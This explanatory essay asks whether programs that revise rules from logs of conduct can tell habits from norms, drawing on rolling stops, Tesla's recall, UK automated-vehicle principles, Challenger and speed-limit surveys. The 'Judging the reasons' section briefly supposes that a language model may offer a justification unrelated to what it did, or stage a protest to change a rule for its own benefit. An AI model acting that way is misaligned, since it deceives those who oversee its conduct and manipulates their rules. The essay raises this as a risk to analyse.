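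### What could fill the gap

The missing premise may be that common practice is evidence of what works. If many drivers have each judged that rolling is safe here, it may well be safe. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 how strong this kind of evidence can be. If each of 101 drivers has a 60% chance of judging correctly, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 100 of them copy the first, the majority is right only 60% of the time. The log records whether each car rolled, but not whether its driver copied another.

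Even independent drivers are mostly judging whether rolling through a stop works for them. The driver saves a few seconds, while someone crossing on foot bears much of the risk. Hayek's argument that surviving customs contain knowledge has a similar limit, because a custom can survive by benefiting those who practise it while harming others. And evidence that a practice works leads to a rule only after somebody has chosen the objective it should serve.

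A better premise is that you shouldn't endanger people who reasonably rely on you to do what everyone else does. Few people would dispute it. Nearly everyone in Britain drives on the left, so a visitor has a duty to drive on the left too. But this doesn't show that the left is better than the right, or that a country must keep its practice. Sweden switched sides overnight in 1967, after warning everyone.

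People at the stop sign expect different things from a car. A driver following closely may expect the car in front to roll through, and hit it when it stops. A pedestrian who can see the sign may expect the car to stop. The driver's expectation is more likely to appear in the log, because a rear-end collision leaves a record, while a pedestrian who has learned not to trust the sign and waits on the kerb until the road is empty leaves almost no trace in the data.

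The remaining candidate is acceptance, the idea that people have agreed to the practice by taking part in it. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), Hume attacked the similar claim that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep. The man doesn't consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Conduct can show acceptance only if people had a reasonable alternative, which Uber's drivers mostly didn't. And even if every driver in town freely accepted rolling stops, they couldn't accept them on behalf of pedestrians.

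### What turns a practice into a norm

Theories of how norms grow out of practice all require something besides the practice. Hart required that people also use the rule to criticise those who break it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined an observer who watches a traffic signal and concludes that cars will probably stop when it turns red. Even a perfect prediction would not show that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and as grounds for complaint when somebody else doesn't.

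*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms. On her account, a social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they expect others to follow it, and also believe that others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. In two offices, say, everyone washes their own cup. People in the first do so only because there are no spare cups, while people in the second also think their colleagues would be annoyed if they didn't. A log of cup-washing would look the same in both offices until somebody bought more cups, when people in the first would lose their reason to wash up.

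Liapis and Panagopoulos apply such accounts to phrases that language models produce and people then adopt. In their view, a common phrase has become a norm of language when people correct those who depart from it, when they expect one another to use it, and when institutions write it into templates or style guides. For example, teachers might start using a model's wording in their feedback and then add it to the marking criteria, so that students lose marks for writing differently. Liapis and Panagopoulos don't claim to have observed this, but they do say that the norm gets its force from what the teachers do, not from the model.

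International lawyers have the most experience of deriving binding rules from conduct. The Statute of the International Court of Justice recognises custom as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law". So a court must find both that states generally act in a certain way and that they do so because they think the law requires it.

In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to accept a particular method of dividing the seabed, partly because other states had used it. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that frequency, or even habit, "is not in itself enough". It found no proof that those states had felt legally obliged to use the method. It also noted that states follow diplomatic protocol almost without exception, but do so out of courtesy or tradition rather than legal duty.

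In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice said that a custom doesn't need perfect compliance. If a state breaks an apparent rule but defends itself by claiming an exception, its defense tends to confirm the rule. A few violations defended this way can therefore be better evidence of a norm than years of silent compliance.

These tests suit norm identification, but they can't support norm synthesis in the same way. When a program drafts a new rule, nobody has yet criticised anyone for breaking it, expected anyone to follow it or accepted it as law. There is a related puzzle in customary law, where it's hard to see how a new custom could begin if the first states to follow it must already believe it is law.

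Passing the tests also doesn't make a norm good. A village can have a cruel custom and criticise anyone who refuses to take part.

### Could a log record any of this?

A log of positions and speeds can't, but a fuller one could hold useful traces.

| Account | What a log could record | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hart: criticism of those who break the rule | complaints, horn use, refusals to cooperate | whether a horn meant "you broke the rule" or "hurry up" |
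| Bicchieri: beliefs about what others expect | survey answers, conduct when nobody is watching | whether people answer honestly, and whether they knew they were being recorded |
| Custom: practice accepted as law | excuses, official statements, protests | whether people conform from duty or from convenience |

The record that Slavkovik and colleagues propose comes closest, because it has a field where an actor can defend breaking a rule, although most drivers would never fill it in. A driver who writes "my passenger was having a heart attack" seems to accept the rule and is asking for an exception, while one who writes "nobody stops here" may be denying that there is a rule.

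Another weakness of asking people what others ought to do is that their answers can depend on how common the conduct is. In *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic in the Stability and Change of Moral Norms* (2018), Lindström, Jangard and colleagues varied how common generous and selfish choices were in a simulated social interaction, and asked participants to judge them. Across nine experiments, participants rated both kinds of choice as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when they were common than when rare.

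So people themselves tend to make the inference Hume warned about. If a city adds a survey to its crossing data and finds that 70% of residents think rolling is fine, some of them may think so because they see it every day. The survey would still be good evidence of what residents believe, but as evidence that rolling is acceptable, it would partly count the same conduct twice.

### Judging the facts and judging the rule

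One shortcut for identifying violations is to have people record only the facts, such as a car's speed at the line, and let software apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same answers as asking people directly whether the rule was broken.

The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a pet code for blocks of flats and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. For each code, they collected 2,000 pictures or short texts, and 20 people judged every item in each of two conditions.

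In the factual condition, participants didn't see the rule. They marked which of the three features were present, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant marked any of them. In the other condition, participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then chose the features that justified their answer.

Participants who judged the rule directly found fewer violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features people already disagreed about.

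Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because people who read the rule knew what the judgment was for. They told a further group the purpose, for example that they were judging whether clothes suited an office or school, and the gap remained. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt somebody. An owner may have to give up a dog that is wrongly found to violate a rule, whereas wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. This is plausible, though the experiment didn't test it directly.

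The researchers then trained models on each set of labels. Those trained on factual labels predicted people's verdicts less accurately and reported too many violations. The loss in accuracy was equivalent to discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. On the forum comments, replacing the factual labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

All the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and their answers affected no real tenant or pupil. The experiment also does not prove that the more lenient verdicts were correct. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts before reaching a verdict, or reach a verdict and then justify it.

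More importantly, the experiment was about applying rules, not making them. The researchers wrote every code beforehand, so the answers can't show whether a block of flats should ban large dogs.

But errors in applying a rule can affect a program that revises it. In an invented example, people reviewing a stop rule find 50 infringements, 12 of which led to a conflict. The rule's necessity score, in Morales's terms, is 12 ÷ 50 = 0.24, above the 0.2 threshold for keeping the rule. Factual labels add 20 borderline infringements that led to no conflict. This stricter reading of the rule lowers its score to 12 ÷ 70, or about 0.17, so the program drops it.

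### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla released a software update that let some of its cars roll through all-way stops, which are junctions where every driver faces a stop sign. Tesla explained how this worked in a filing to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could roll through at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only if:

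- the function was switched on in the car's settings;
- the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction;
- visibility was good enough; and
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Otherwise the car came to a full stop. In January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, Tesla decided to recall the 53,822 cars that might have the function and disable it with another update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries that the function had caused.

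Many human drivers also roll through empty junctions, often looking around less carefully than these conditions required. With no harmful infringements on record, Morales's scoring would give the stop rule a necessity of zero at such junctions, and the program would drop it.

The absence of known collisions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the filing doesn't give the number of times cars rolled through. If they did so 10,000 times without a collision, the true risk could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300 per roll, using the usual 95% confidence limit. A million collision-free rolls would lower that limit to about 1 in 330,000. Even then, someone would have to compare the risk of rolling through with the risk of stopping fully, and decide how much risk to pedestrians is acceptable to save a few seconds.

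Many drivers roll through stop signs, but that doesn't show they have abandoned the rule. A driver stopped by the police will probably say that the junction was empty, not that drivers no longer have to stop at stop signs. By the reasoning in the Nicaragua case, that excuse supports the rule.

The filing says that entering such a junction without stopping "may increase the risk of collision", but doesn't measure the increase. So the recall enforced the existing rule without showing that Tesla's exception was bad. Legislatures can make such exceptions. In *Tesla vehicles recalled for rolling past stop signs*, Green Car Reports notes that several US states let cyclists roll through stop signs, although it knew of none that let cars do so. A state considering a similar exception for cars could use Tesla's logs as evidence.

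Tesla designed the rolling-stop function and its conditions, so it wasn't a learned norm. The speed cap of 2.5 metres per second looks more like a round number somebody picked than a threshold that emerged from data. But a system that learned to drive by copying people could acquire the same habit without anyone choosing it. Disabling the function didn't end the problem. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas the following year, and the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour again included cars that failed to stop completely at stop signs.

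### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain is trying to settle in advance which drivers' conduct should set the standard for self-driving vehicles. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

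In June 2026, the government published a draft standard in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The department says this standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or capable but careless. It therefore differs from reading "reasonable care" as average conduct, which Sheppard expects will tempt programmers.

Being safer than the average driver is therefore not enough. The department cites research by Waymo, a US robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. The department treats this as evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver, but is more cautious about whether they match a careful and competent one.

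The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Britain has too few self-driving vehicles to produce reliable figures soon, and collision counts would arrive too late to help decide whether to let a vehicle onto the road. The draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and taking care around vulnerable road users.

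People helped to shape this standard by discussing it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Many drivers thought that most people drive carefully and competently, but many non-drivers often felt unsafe on the road. A log of the traffic in Leicester couldn't have settled this, because the two groups disagreed about how much care drivers owe to other people.

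Participants generally accepted the standard once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. They wanted the government to set it, and distrusted safety information directly from manufacturers. Six workshops can't represent the whole country, and the researchers recommended testing the wording on a representative sample.

The standard isn't yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) still described the statement as a draft on 27 November. The transport minister Lightwood announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027. It will take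 effect only if both Houses approve it.

The draft's tenth principle deals most directly with common conduct. If developers use data from human drivers, or compare their vehicles with them, those drivers should be unimpaired and undistracted, and should "follow traffic rules". A company therefore couldn't defend a rolling stop by showing how many drivers do it, because drivers who break traffic rules wouldn't belong in the comparison. Under another principle, self-driving vehicles should obey traffic law.

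Like the lock on the delivery robots' wheels, this filter leaves no records of the alternative, which is a problem for anyone who wants to learn new rules from the same data. Officials deciding whether to keep a stop sign would need a second set of records that includes the drivers who ignored it.

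## What does a broken rule tell the rule-maker?

Suppose the officials get their second set of records, and it shows that delivery robots skipped a required stop 300 times last month. The rule may be bad, but the log could look much the same if a robot had a faulty sensor, an operator was saving time, a robot was clearing the way for an ambulance, or a company was protesting against the rule. A program that counts every violation against the rule will scrap rules that people need, but it would never find a bad rule if it counted them all against the robot instead.

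### Four kinds of disobedience

Slavkovik and colleagues propose sorting violations before anyone acts on them. They set aside unintentional ones, such as those by an agent that didn't know the rule, and divide the deliberate ones into four types.

| Type | Example | Attitude to publicity | Reason given | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | hides it | none that would justify it | penalty, and perhaps better monitoring |
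| Exception | a robot guide dog refuses to go forward because a car is running the red light | indifferent | why the rule shouldn't apply here | no penalty, or a smaller one |
| Civil disobedience | activists post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks | announces it | why the rule should change | penalty, and a record for people who review the rules |
| Trolling | a rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter to them | announces it | none | penalty, but no record for rule review |

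The system sorts violations by elimination. It first looks for a justification, which must be relevant and fit both the agent's account and any reliable evidence. If the justification is acceptable under the policy on penalties, the case is an exception. The system then looks for a valid excuse, which would make the violation unintentional. A violation counts as civil disobedience only if the agent announced it, explained it, presented it as a protest against the rule and showed that it accepts the penalty. A troll also announces the violation, but gives no reason and wants the penalty. Any remaining case is a direct violation.

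Only civil disobedience counts as a reason to reform the rule. An agent that claims an exception wants the rule waived once and may not otherwise object to it. A taxi that speeds to save time shows at most that the fine is too low or that there are too few cameras. A troll would break any speed limit, so its conduct can't show which limits are bad. That conduct may still be a reason to change the penalty.

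This seems too narrow, because people often break a bad rule without announcing it. When hundreds of people a day cut across a lawn, the worn track is good evidence that the path is in the wrong place. The scheme would classify them all as direct violations, and the people who decide where the paths go would not be told. Frequent exceptions can also show that a rule needs changing. If a city waives a thousand speeding fines a year for medical emergencies, it should probably write an exemption into the rule. Slavkovik and colleagues themselves call disobedience a possible symptom of rules that don't serve their purpose, so it would make sense to alert a reviewer whenever direct violations or exceptions accumulate.

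### Judging the reasons

The scheme depends on agents giving reasons. A delivery robot that skips a stop normally gives none, so its violation is classed as direct by default. A language model can produce a reason for almost anything, and that reason may have had nothing to do with what it did. An agent could even break a rule and stage a protest to get the rule changed for its own benefit.

Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested the scheme on real or simulated cases. They argue that building a toy system would have taught them no more about the scheme's weaknesses than analysing the concepts did. That may be true of the definitions, but only a trial could show how often cases end up in the wrong category. They also assume that the institution sorting the cases never makes a mistake, and they leave appeals for later work.

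Courts have had much more practice at judging reasons. Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, use court cases to work out when software agents might justifiably break a rule. They list four kinds of reason: protecting the interests of the person the agent serves, respecting that person's values, serving the public interest, and protesting. In one Vermont case from 1910, a man tied his boat to a stranger's dock during a storm, and the court held that he wasn't trespassing because he needed to keep his family safe.

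They also adapt three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose a self-driving car crosses to the wrong side of the road and reports that it was avoiding a collision:

1. Was a collision really about to happen?
2. Did the car's software predict one, even if wrongly?
3. Was it sensible to risk a head-on crash to avoid this collision?

Rule-makers can often answer the first question from sensor logs, and they may be able to answer the second from records of the software's predictions. The third also requires them to judge which risks are worth taking, and more logs wouldn't replace that judgment.

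People can disagree about a violation even when they agree on what happened. Gill's *Rule Breaking in Organizations* reviews 254 publications and finds four kinds of explanation. In the first two, employees break rules to benefit themselves or to help someone else. In the other two, the people around them lead them into rule breaking that is harmful ("corrupted") or helpful ("edified"). A nurse who skips a form to treat a patient sooner might seem helpful to a colleague and careless to a manager. Gill notes that managers often see selfishness as the main motive and therefore punish rule breakers. If a program learns from violations that those managers labeled, it will classify the nurse's violation as they would.

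The reason a state gives for breaking a rule can also reverse what the violation seems to show. In the Nicaragua case, the United States justified its use of force as helping El Salvador defend itself. The International Court of Justice rejected that justification, but by the court's reasoning, even the failed attempt confirmed the ban on force. A program that only counted how often states keep the ban would have treated the same conduct as evidence against the ban.

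"Everyone does it" is a different sort of excuse. Slavkovik and colleagues note that earlier researchers recognised it, and their own scheme treats a violation with a valid excuse as unintentional. But "everyone does it", like "nobody stops here", may mean that people no longer treat the rule as binding.

### Three hundred harmless violations

A program could avoid all these difficulties by ignoring reasons and counting how often a violation leads to harm, as Morales's necessity score does. But a low count can mislead in at least three ways.

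The first problem is that harm may be too rare to appear in the log, which also weakened Tesla's collision-free record. If robots skip a stop 300 times without an accident, the observed accident rate is zero. But if the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 accident-free crossings in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, we can't rule out a rate of about 1% from the log. If the city drops the rule and robots skip the stop a million times, up to 10,000 accidents would be consistent with those records.

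If no violation has caused harm, dividing three by the number of violations gives a rough upper limit on the chance that one will. To get that limit down to 1 in 100,000, a city would need about 300,000 harmless violations. A fleet that makes 125,000 crossings a day, as Starship's does, could record that many in three days if every crossing broke the rule. If the harm is a death, the city might want a limit of 1 in 100 million, which would take the same fleet more than six years.

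The calculation also assumes that the violations are independent and resemble future ones. For example, three hundred crossings by one robot at a quiet corner on dry mornings are poor evidence about crossings at a school gate in the rain.

The second trap is that breaking a rule may be harmless only because nearly everyone else keeps it. Hale, Borys and Adams point out in *Safety regulation* that a rule about which side of the road to use makes other drivers predictable. A driver who breaks the rule still benefits from the predictability of everyone else.

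Suppose two cars reach an all-way stop from different streets at the same moment and risk colliding only if neither stops. If 5% of drivers roll through, both cars roll in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of these meetings, or 1 in 400. A program might classify the stop as unnecessary because collisions are rare. If the city then removes the rule and 80% of drivers roll through, both cars roll in 64% of the meetings, which is 256 times as many. Drivers would probably look around more carefully once they couldn't count on each other to stop, so collisions would rise by less than that, but data collected under the rule couldn't show how much they would rise.

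Rolling through a stop sign may be safe only because other drivers stop. One way to test this is to compare junctions where 5%, 20% and 50% of drivers roll through. If each violation is more dangerous where violations are more common, the rule-breakers have probably been relying on other drivers to comply. The comparison has to account for other differences between the junctions, since drivers may roll through more often where the view is clear.

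The third trap is missing evidence. When everybody keeps a rule, as with the robots whose wheels lock at the kerb, there is no record of what happens when it is broken. The necessity score is then zero divided by zero. Full compliance might mean that the rule is vital, that people fear the penalty, or that they would behave this way anyway. Hale and colleagues make a similar point about safety regulations that force every company to use the same method, because nobody can see whether another method works better.

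Nearly full compliance can mislead the program more than full compliance, because the program can learn from the few violations that remain, and the people who commit them may not be typical. If only ambulance crews and drunk drivers break a speed limit, their accident rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary drivers would crash at the same speed. Records from before the rule existed, or from a similar city without it, would be more useful.

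### Rules that do nothing by themselves

A rule can be useful even if breaking it harms nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. The term doesn't imply that the people who follow the rule consider it silly.

Their main example comes from ethnographers' work with the Awá, a people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers on their arrows, use only dark feathers, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man made extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mocked him. By Hart's test, their mockery showed that there was a rule and not just a habit.

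Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, members meet in pairs, and an outsider may break a rule at the expense of one of them. The other member, the bystander, either always punishes violations or never does. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 point otherwise. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change, but the victim still learns whether the bystander punishes violations. Members use this information to decide whether to stay in the group.

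The simulations used groups of 100 agents with different proportions of silly rules. When members wrongly came to believe that punishers were scarce, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members, who had more chances to discover the mistake. When punishers really had become too scarce for membership to be worthwhile, the same groups broke up sooner. Both results depended on members losing very few points to silly rules. When members lost 0.02 points per encounter for showing a willingness to punish, groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed.

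A building site might have a rule about safety harnesses that applies twice a week and a rule about name badges that applies 500 times a day. If supervisors stop mentioning missing badges, workers may suspect within hours that nobody is enforcing the harness rule either. A program that scored each rule separately would drop the badge rule because breaking it does no harm, and the site would lose an early sign that enforcement has lapsed.

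I'm not convinced that this saves many useless rules. In the model, anyone who punishes one violation punishes them all, but a good supervisor might ignore badges to concentrate on harnesses. The model also includes the burden of enforcing a silly rule but not the burden of obeying it, because the people who must obey are outside the group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a rule that requires people to cover their heads in public. A woman who doesn't want to cover her head could reasonably object that her neighbours should find another way to check whether the law still works.

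Later simulations give the idea some further support. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), agents foraged for berries, some of which made them ill after a delay. A taboo on the poisonous berries helped because agents were punished immediately for eating them. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry gave agents more practice at punishing and complying, so they learned both more quickly and reliably. The group did better as a result, but only in the middle stages of learning.

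Current language models are bad at telling a silly rule from a habit. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, placed a newcomer among agents that refused to share their reasoning with anyone who broke a hidden norm. In one test, the norm was to include a certain symbol in every message. The other agents also used a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish", but didn't require them. One newcomer concluded that every response had to include all four. The newcomers that followed the real norm best also copied the most habits, and kept doing so even when it was penalized. A program with the same weakness might turn a group's habits into rules and then record violations of them.

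### Challenger

Rare harm and missing evidence both contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which killed all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded these seals, which wasn't supposed to happen.

In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes what followed. When the erosion first appeared, engineers ran tests and thought they understood it. The next launch went well, but the erosion came back a few launches later. Each time, a second O-ring held. NASA waived the requirements for the seals rather than stopping flights to redesign the joint, and in Vaughan's words it "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

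Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, and argues in *System Effects* that it didn't require anybody to hide bad news or knowingly gamble with lives. When one flight had damage and the next had none, engineers were convinced that they had fixed the problem. They saw unusually bad damage as a freak event, and once damage became frequent, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each decision to fly then became part of the evidence for the next.

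By then the shuttle had flown 24 times without a failure. Even if every launch had been alike, 24 successes couldn't rule out a failure rate of about 12%. And Challenger's last launch took place in much colder weather than the others. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe. NASA had no data from launches in such cold, and the managers treated the lack of data as a reason to go ahead.

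People made all these decisions after discussing them, but deliberation offers no protection when everyone starts from the same mistaken assessment. NASA's review before each flight was formal, adversarial and open to all, but the reviewers relied on the project engineers for their information, and so they approved what the engineers had already accepted. Seventeen years later, foam debris destroyed the shuttle Columbia after NASA had grown used to foam hitting its spacecraft.

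A program that revises rules from recent violations could drift in the same way, only faster. Suppose it raises a limit by 10% whenever the latest batch of violations did no harm. After seven rounds the limit will have nearly doubled, though no single change looked large. The program's designer made this possible by letting it use the latest limit as its only baseline. It would be safer to compare every proposal with the original limit as well, and to keep a record of why people chose it.

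### Asking the people who broke the rule

Deviations can also lead to better rules. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, reviewed research on workplace safety rules and found two opposing views. The first is that rules are fixed limits and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. The second is that skilled workers constantly have to adapt rules to situations the rule-writers didn't foresee, and that doing this well is part of being competent.

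Hale and Borys try to combine the two. Hale and colleagues describe a version in which managers monitor how people use a rule and, when they find violations, ask whether the cause lies in the rule or in the people who should have followed it. They then enforce the rule, redesign it or scrap it. The workers who use the rule help judge and rewrite it, because they are likely to know why it is hard to follow. This process is close to the loop that Dell'Anna's program runs, except that people discuss why a violation happened before deciding what it is evidence for.

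Hale and Borys proposed their framework as something to test in the field, so their paper doesn't show that the framework makes work safer. Some American transport companies had already tried something similar. For years, railways had tended to add a rule after any injury that no existing rule covered, and mergers had left them with hundreds of overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules. Several companies then handed most of the rewriting to teams of front-line workers. A rule could stay only if people could follow it 100% of the time and it described the only proper way to do the job, and the rest became advice.

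The Federal Railroad Administration's *The Impact of Participatory Safety Rules Revision on Incident Rates* (2007) examined three railways and a barge company that had done this. Managers and workers reported clearer rules and better compliance. At one railway, Kansas City Southern, the rate of injuries and other incidents fell significantly from 1999. But the company had also started treating violations as something to learn from and had hired a consultant to build trust, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects. Incidents also fell at the two other companies whose figures they analysed, but they couldn't confidently credit the new rules. The results are encouraging, but the researchers called the outcome data statistically inconclusive overall.

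The workers' own solutions need checking too. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, interviewed 12 members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which goals such as safety and productivity conflicted. The squadron had developed unofficial routines for coping with them. For example, requesting land for an exercise took at least two weeks of paperwork, so members summarised everything the authorities needed on a single page, which broke no rule. Most of the routines seemed to help, but the squadron passed them on informally and sometimes hid them from outsiders, and the researchers found no evidence that anyone had tested them for new risks. Logs of violations and accidents would not have included a routine that broke no rule and hadn't yet caused an accident, even if it was dangerous.

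Railway workers also have a strong reason to get safety rules right, because they are often the ones a bad rule would injure. A bad rule usually wouldn't injure robot operators, so a city that asked only them why their robots keep skipping a stop might get an accurate account of how the stop burdens them but hear very little about how it helps anyone else.

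## What happens when those who must follow a rule supply the data that sets it?

A city that asked only robot operators about its stop rule would do roughly what American traffic engineers have done with drivers since about the 1940s. Engineers measure how fast people already drive on a stretch of road and set the limit close to the speed that 85% of them don't exceed. This is the first degree of handover, and it involves no learning program. But engineers have used the method for so long that it offers some of the best evidence on what happens when a rule depends on the conduct it regulates.

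### How drivers came to set the limit

State law sets default speed limits, such as 55 mph for two-lane highways. To post a different limit, an agency normally has to do an engineering study of the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Reducing Speeding-Related Crashes Involving Passenger Vehicles* (2017) describes the usual method. An engineer measures the speeds of a sample of cars not held up by junctions or slower vehicles, then finds the speed that 85% of them don't exceed. If the 85th-slowest car out of 100 is doing 43 mph, the engineer would usually post a limit of 45.

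A speed study can surprise the people who asked for it. *Today's speed limits grew out of studies on rural roads* (McMurray, 2025) describes Mitchaw Road in Ohio, which passes an assisted living community, a church, two schools and a busy park. The limit was 55 mph, and local officials wanted 40 or lower. The county's engineers studied the traffic and found that the rule called for 60. The limit stayed at 55 because Ohio law sets its own maximum for each type of road. The county engineer told McMurray that it's very difficult to make good decisions without data. But the figure of 60 came only from the speeds of cars, and a speed survey can't measure how many people would walk to the park if the traffic were slower.

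Early speed limits weren't based on surveys of how fast people drove. Connecticut became the first state to impose a limit in 1901, at 8 mph in cities, according to the US National Academies. A model traffic code of 1926 added a general duty to drive at a speed that was reasonable and prudent for the conditions. This duty was a standard in Kaplow's sense, and engineers needed a way to turn it into a number. In 1937, a committee of the non-profit National Safety Council reasoned that most drivers must be choosing safe speeds, since there was only one injury accident for every 250,000 miles driven. By that reasoning, engineers could find a prudent speed by measuring how fast most drivers went.

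Harold Hammond and Franklin Kreml, who first proposed the rule, didn't trust it completely. In a 1938 pamphlet for police, they recommended starting from the speed that 85% of drivers don't exceed, but insisted on then adjusting it for accidents in which speed had played a part. Later writers increasingly left out the adjustment and described the 85th-percentile speed as the safe speed.

### The case for trusting drivers

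Drivers can see the bends, the driveways and how far ahead the road is clear, and a speed survey combines the judgment of hundreds of them. Hayek made a similar argument about knowledge that no planner holds. The National Academies' *Posted Speed Limit Setting Procedure and Tool* (2021) reports that supporters also think a limit near the 85th percentile encourages cars to travel at similar speeds and seems fair because it treats most people's driving as lawful.

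It also helps with enforcement. A 1985 federal summary, reproduced in part by the State of Maine, points out that if police allow a further 5 mph, they can concentrate on drivers who are clearly at risk. When nearly everyone breaks the limit, officers could stop almost anyone, and having to choose whom invites the favouritism that clear rules are supposed to prevent.

Jay Beeber of the National Motorists Association, which campaigns for drivers, told McMurray that people drive according to the road, whatever number is on the sign. He thinks it would be unfair to build a road that encourages people to drive at 45, post a limit of 30 and then fine them. The Federal Highway Administration, which is responsible for national road standards, has similarly advised that most drivers should find a limit reasonable, and that an agency that wants a lower one should use engineering or other measures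 to slow traffic enough to support it.

The claim that the 85th-percentile speed is the safest has much weaker support. It came mainly from a study that David Solomon published in 1964, using crashes from the late 1950s on rural highways with two or four lanes. Drivers who went much faster or much slower than the rest crashed disproportionately often. But the slow group can include cars that were hit from behind while slowing to turn. In 2009, the engineer Ezra Hauer found that the excess risk at low and high speeds shrank considerably once he removed turning cars from the analysis. The National Transportation Safety Board found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed has the lowest crash rate on every type of road. Even on the roads Solomon studied, drivers' crash rates don't measure the danger to people walking beside the road.

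### Do limits and speeds push each other up?

The best-known objection to setting speed limits from measured speeds is that the limits keep rising. Many drivers go a little over the limit because they expect the police to overlook a small excess. A survey therefore finds an 85th-percentile speed above the limit, and engineers raise the limit to match. Drivers then exceed the new limit by the same amount, and the next survey leads to another increase. The National Academies call this "speed creep".

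The National Transportation Safety Board's main example is Texas, which raised the speed limit on a 45-mile stretch of State Highway 130 from 70 to 75 mph in 2011 and to 80 a year later. Part of the road now has a limit of 85. Those dates fit the objection, but they don't show that faster driving after the first increase caused the second.

The evidence is better for one half of the cycle, in which higher limits make people drive faster. When Utah raised the limit from 75 to 80 mph on parts of its rural interstates, cars in those zones sped up by an average of 3.1 mph. They were also 122% more likely to exceed 80 than researchers would have expected without the change. At three nearby places where the limit was still 75, cars sped up by 2.6 mph. This may be because drivers who have just been travelling fast tend to underestimate their speed. After California raised some rural limits in 1987,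 researchers found faster traffic on freeways two hours' drive from the nearest road with a new limit, though speeds there might have been rising anyway.

The main contrary evidence comes from the Federal Highway Administration's *Effects of Raising and Lowering Speed Limits on Selected Roadway Sections* (1997), which measured traffic before and after agencies in 22 states changed the limit at 100 sites. The agencies lowered the limit by 5 to 20 mph at 59 sites and raised it by 5 to 15 mph at the other 41. The study also measured traffic at 83 comparison sites where the limit stayed the same.

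Drivers hardly changed their speed when the limit changed. When the researchers grouped the sites by the size of the change in the limit, speeds in every group moved by less than 1.5 mph. Violations still rose sharply where agencies lowered the limit and fell where they raised it, because nearly the same speeds were now measured against a different limit. A program that received only the compliance data would record these shifts as changes in obedience, although people were driving much as they always had.

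The study covered 6,307 crashes and found no clear change in their number, which isn't strong evidence that limits make no difference to safety. An earlier version, *Summary of Findings*, reports that crashes fell by 6.7% where agencies raised the limit, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 21% fall to a 10% rise.

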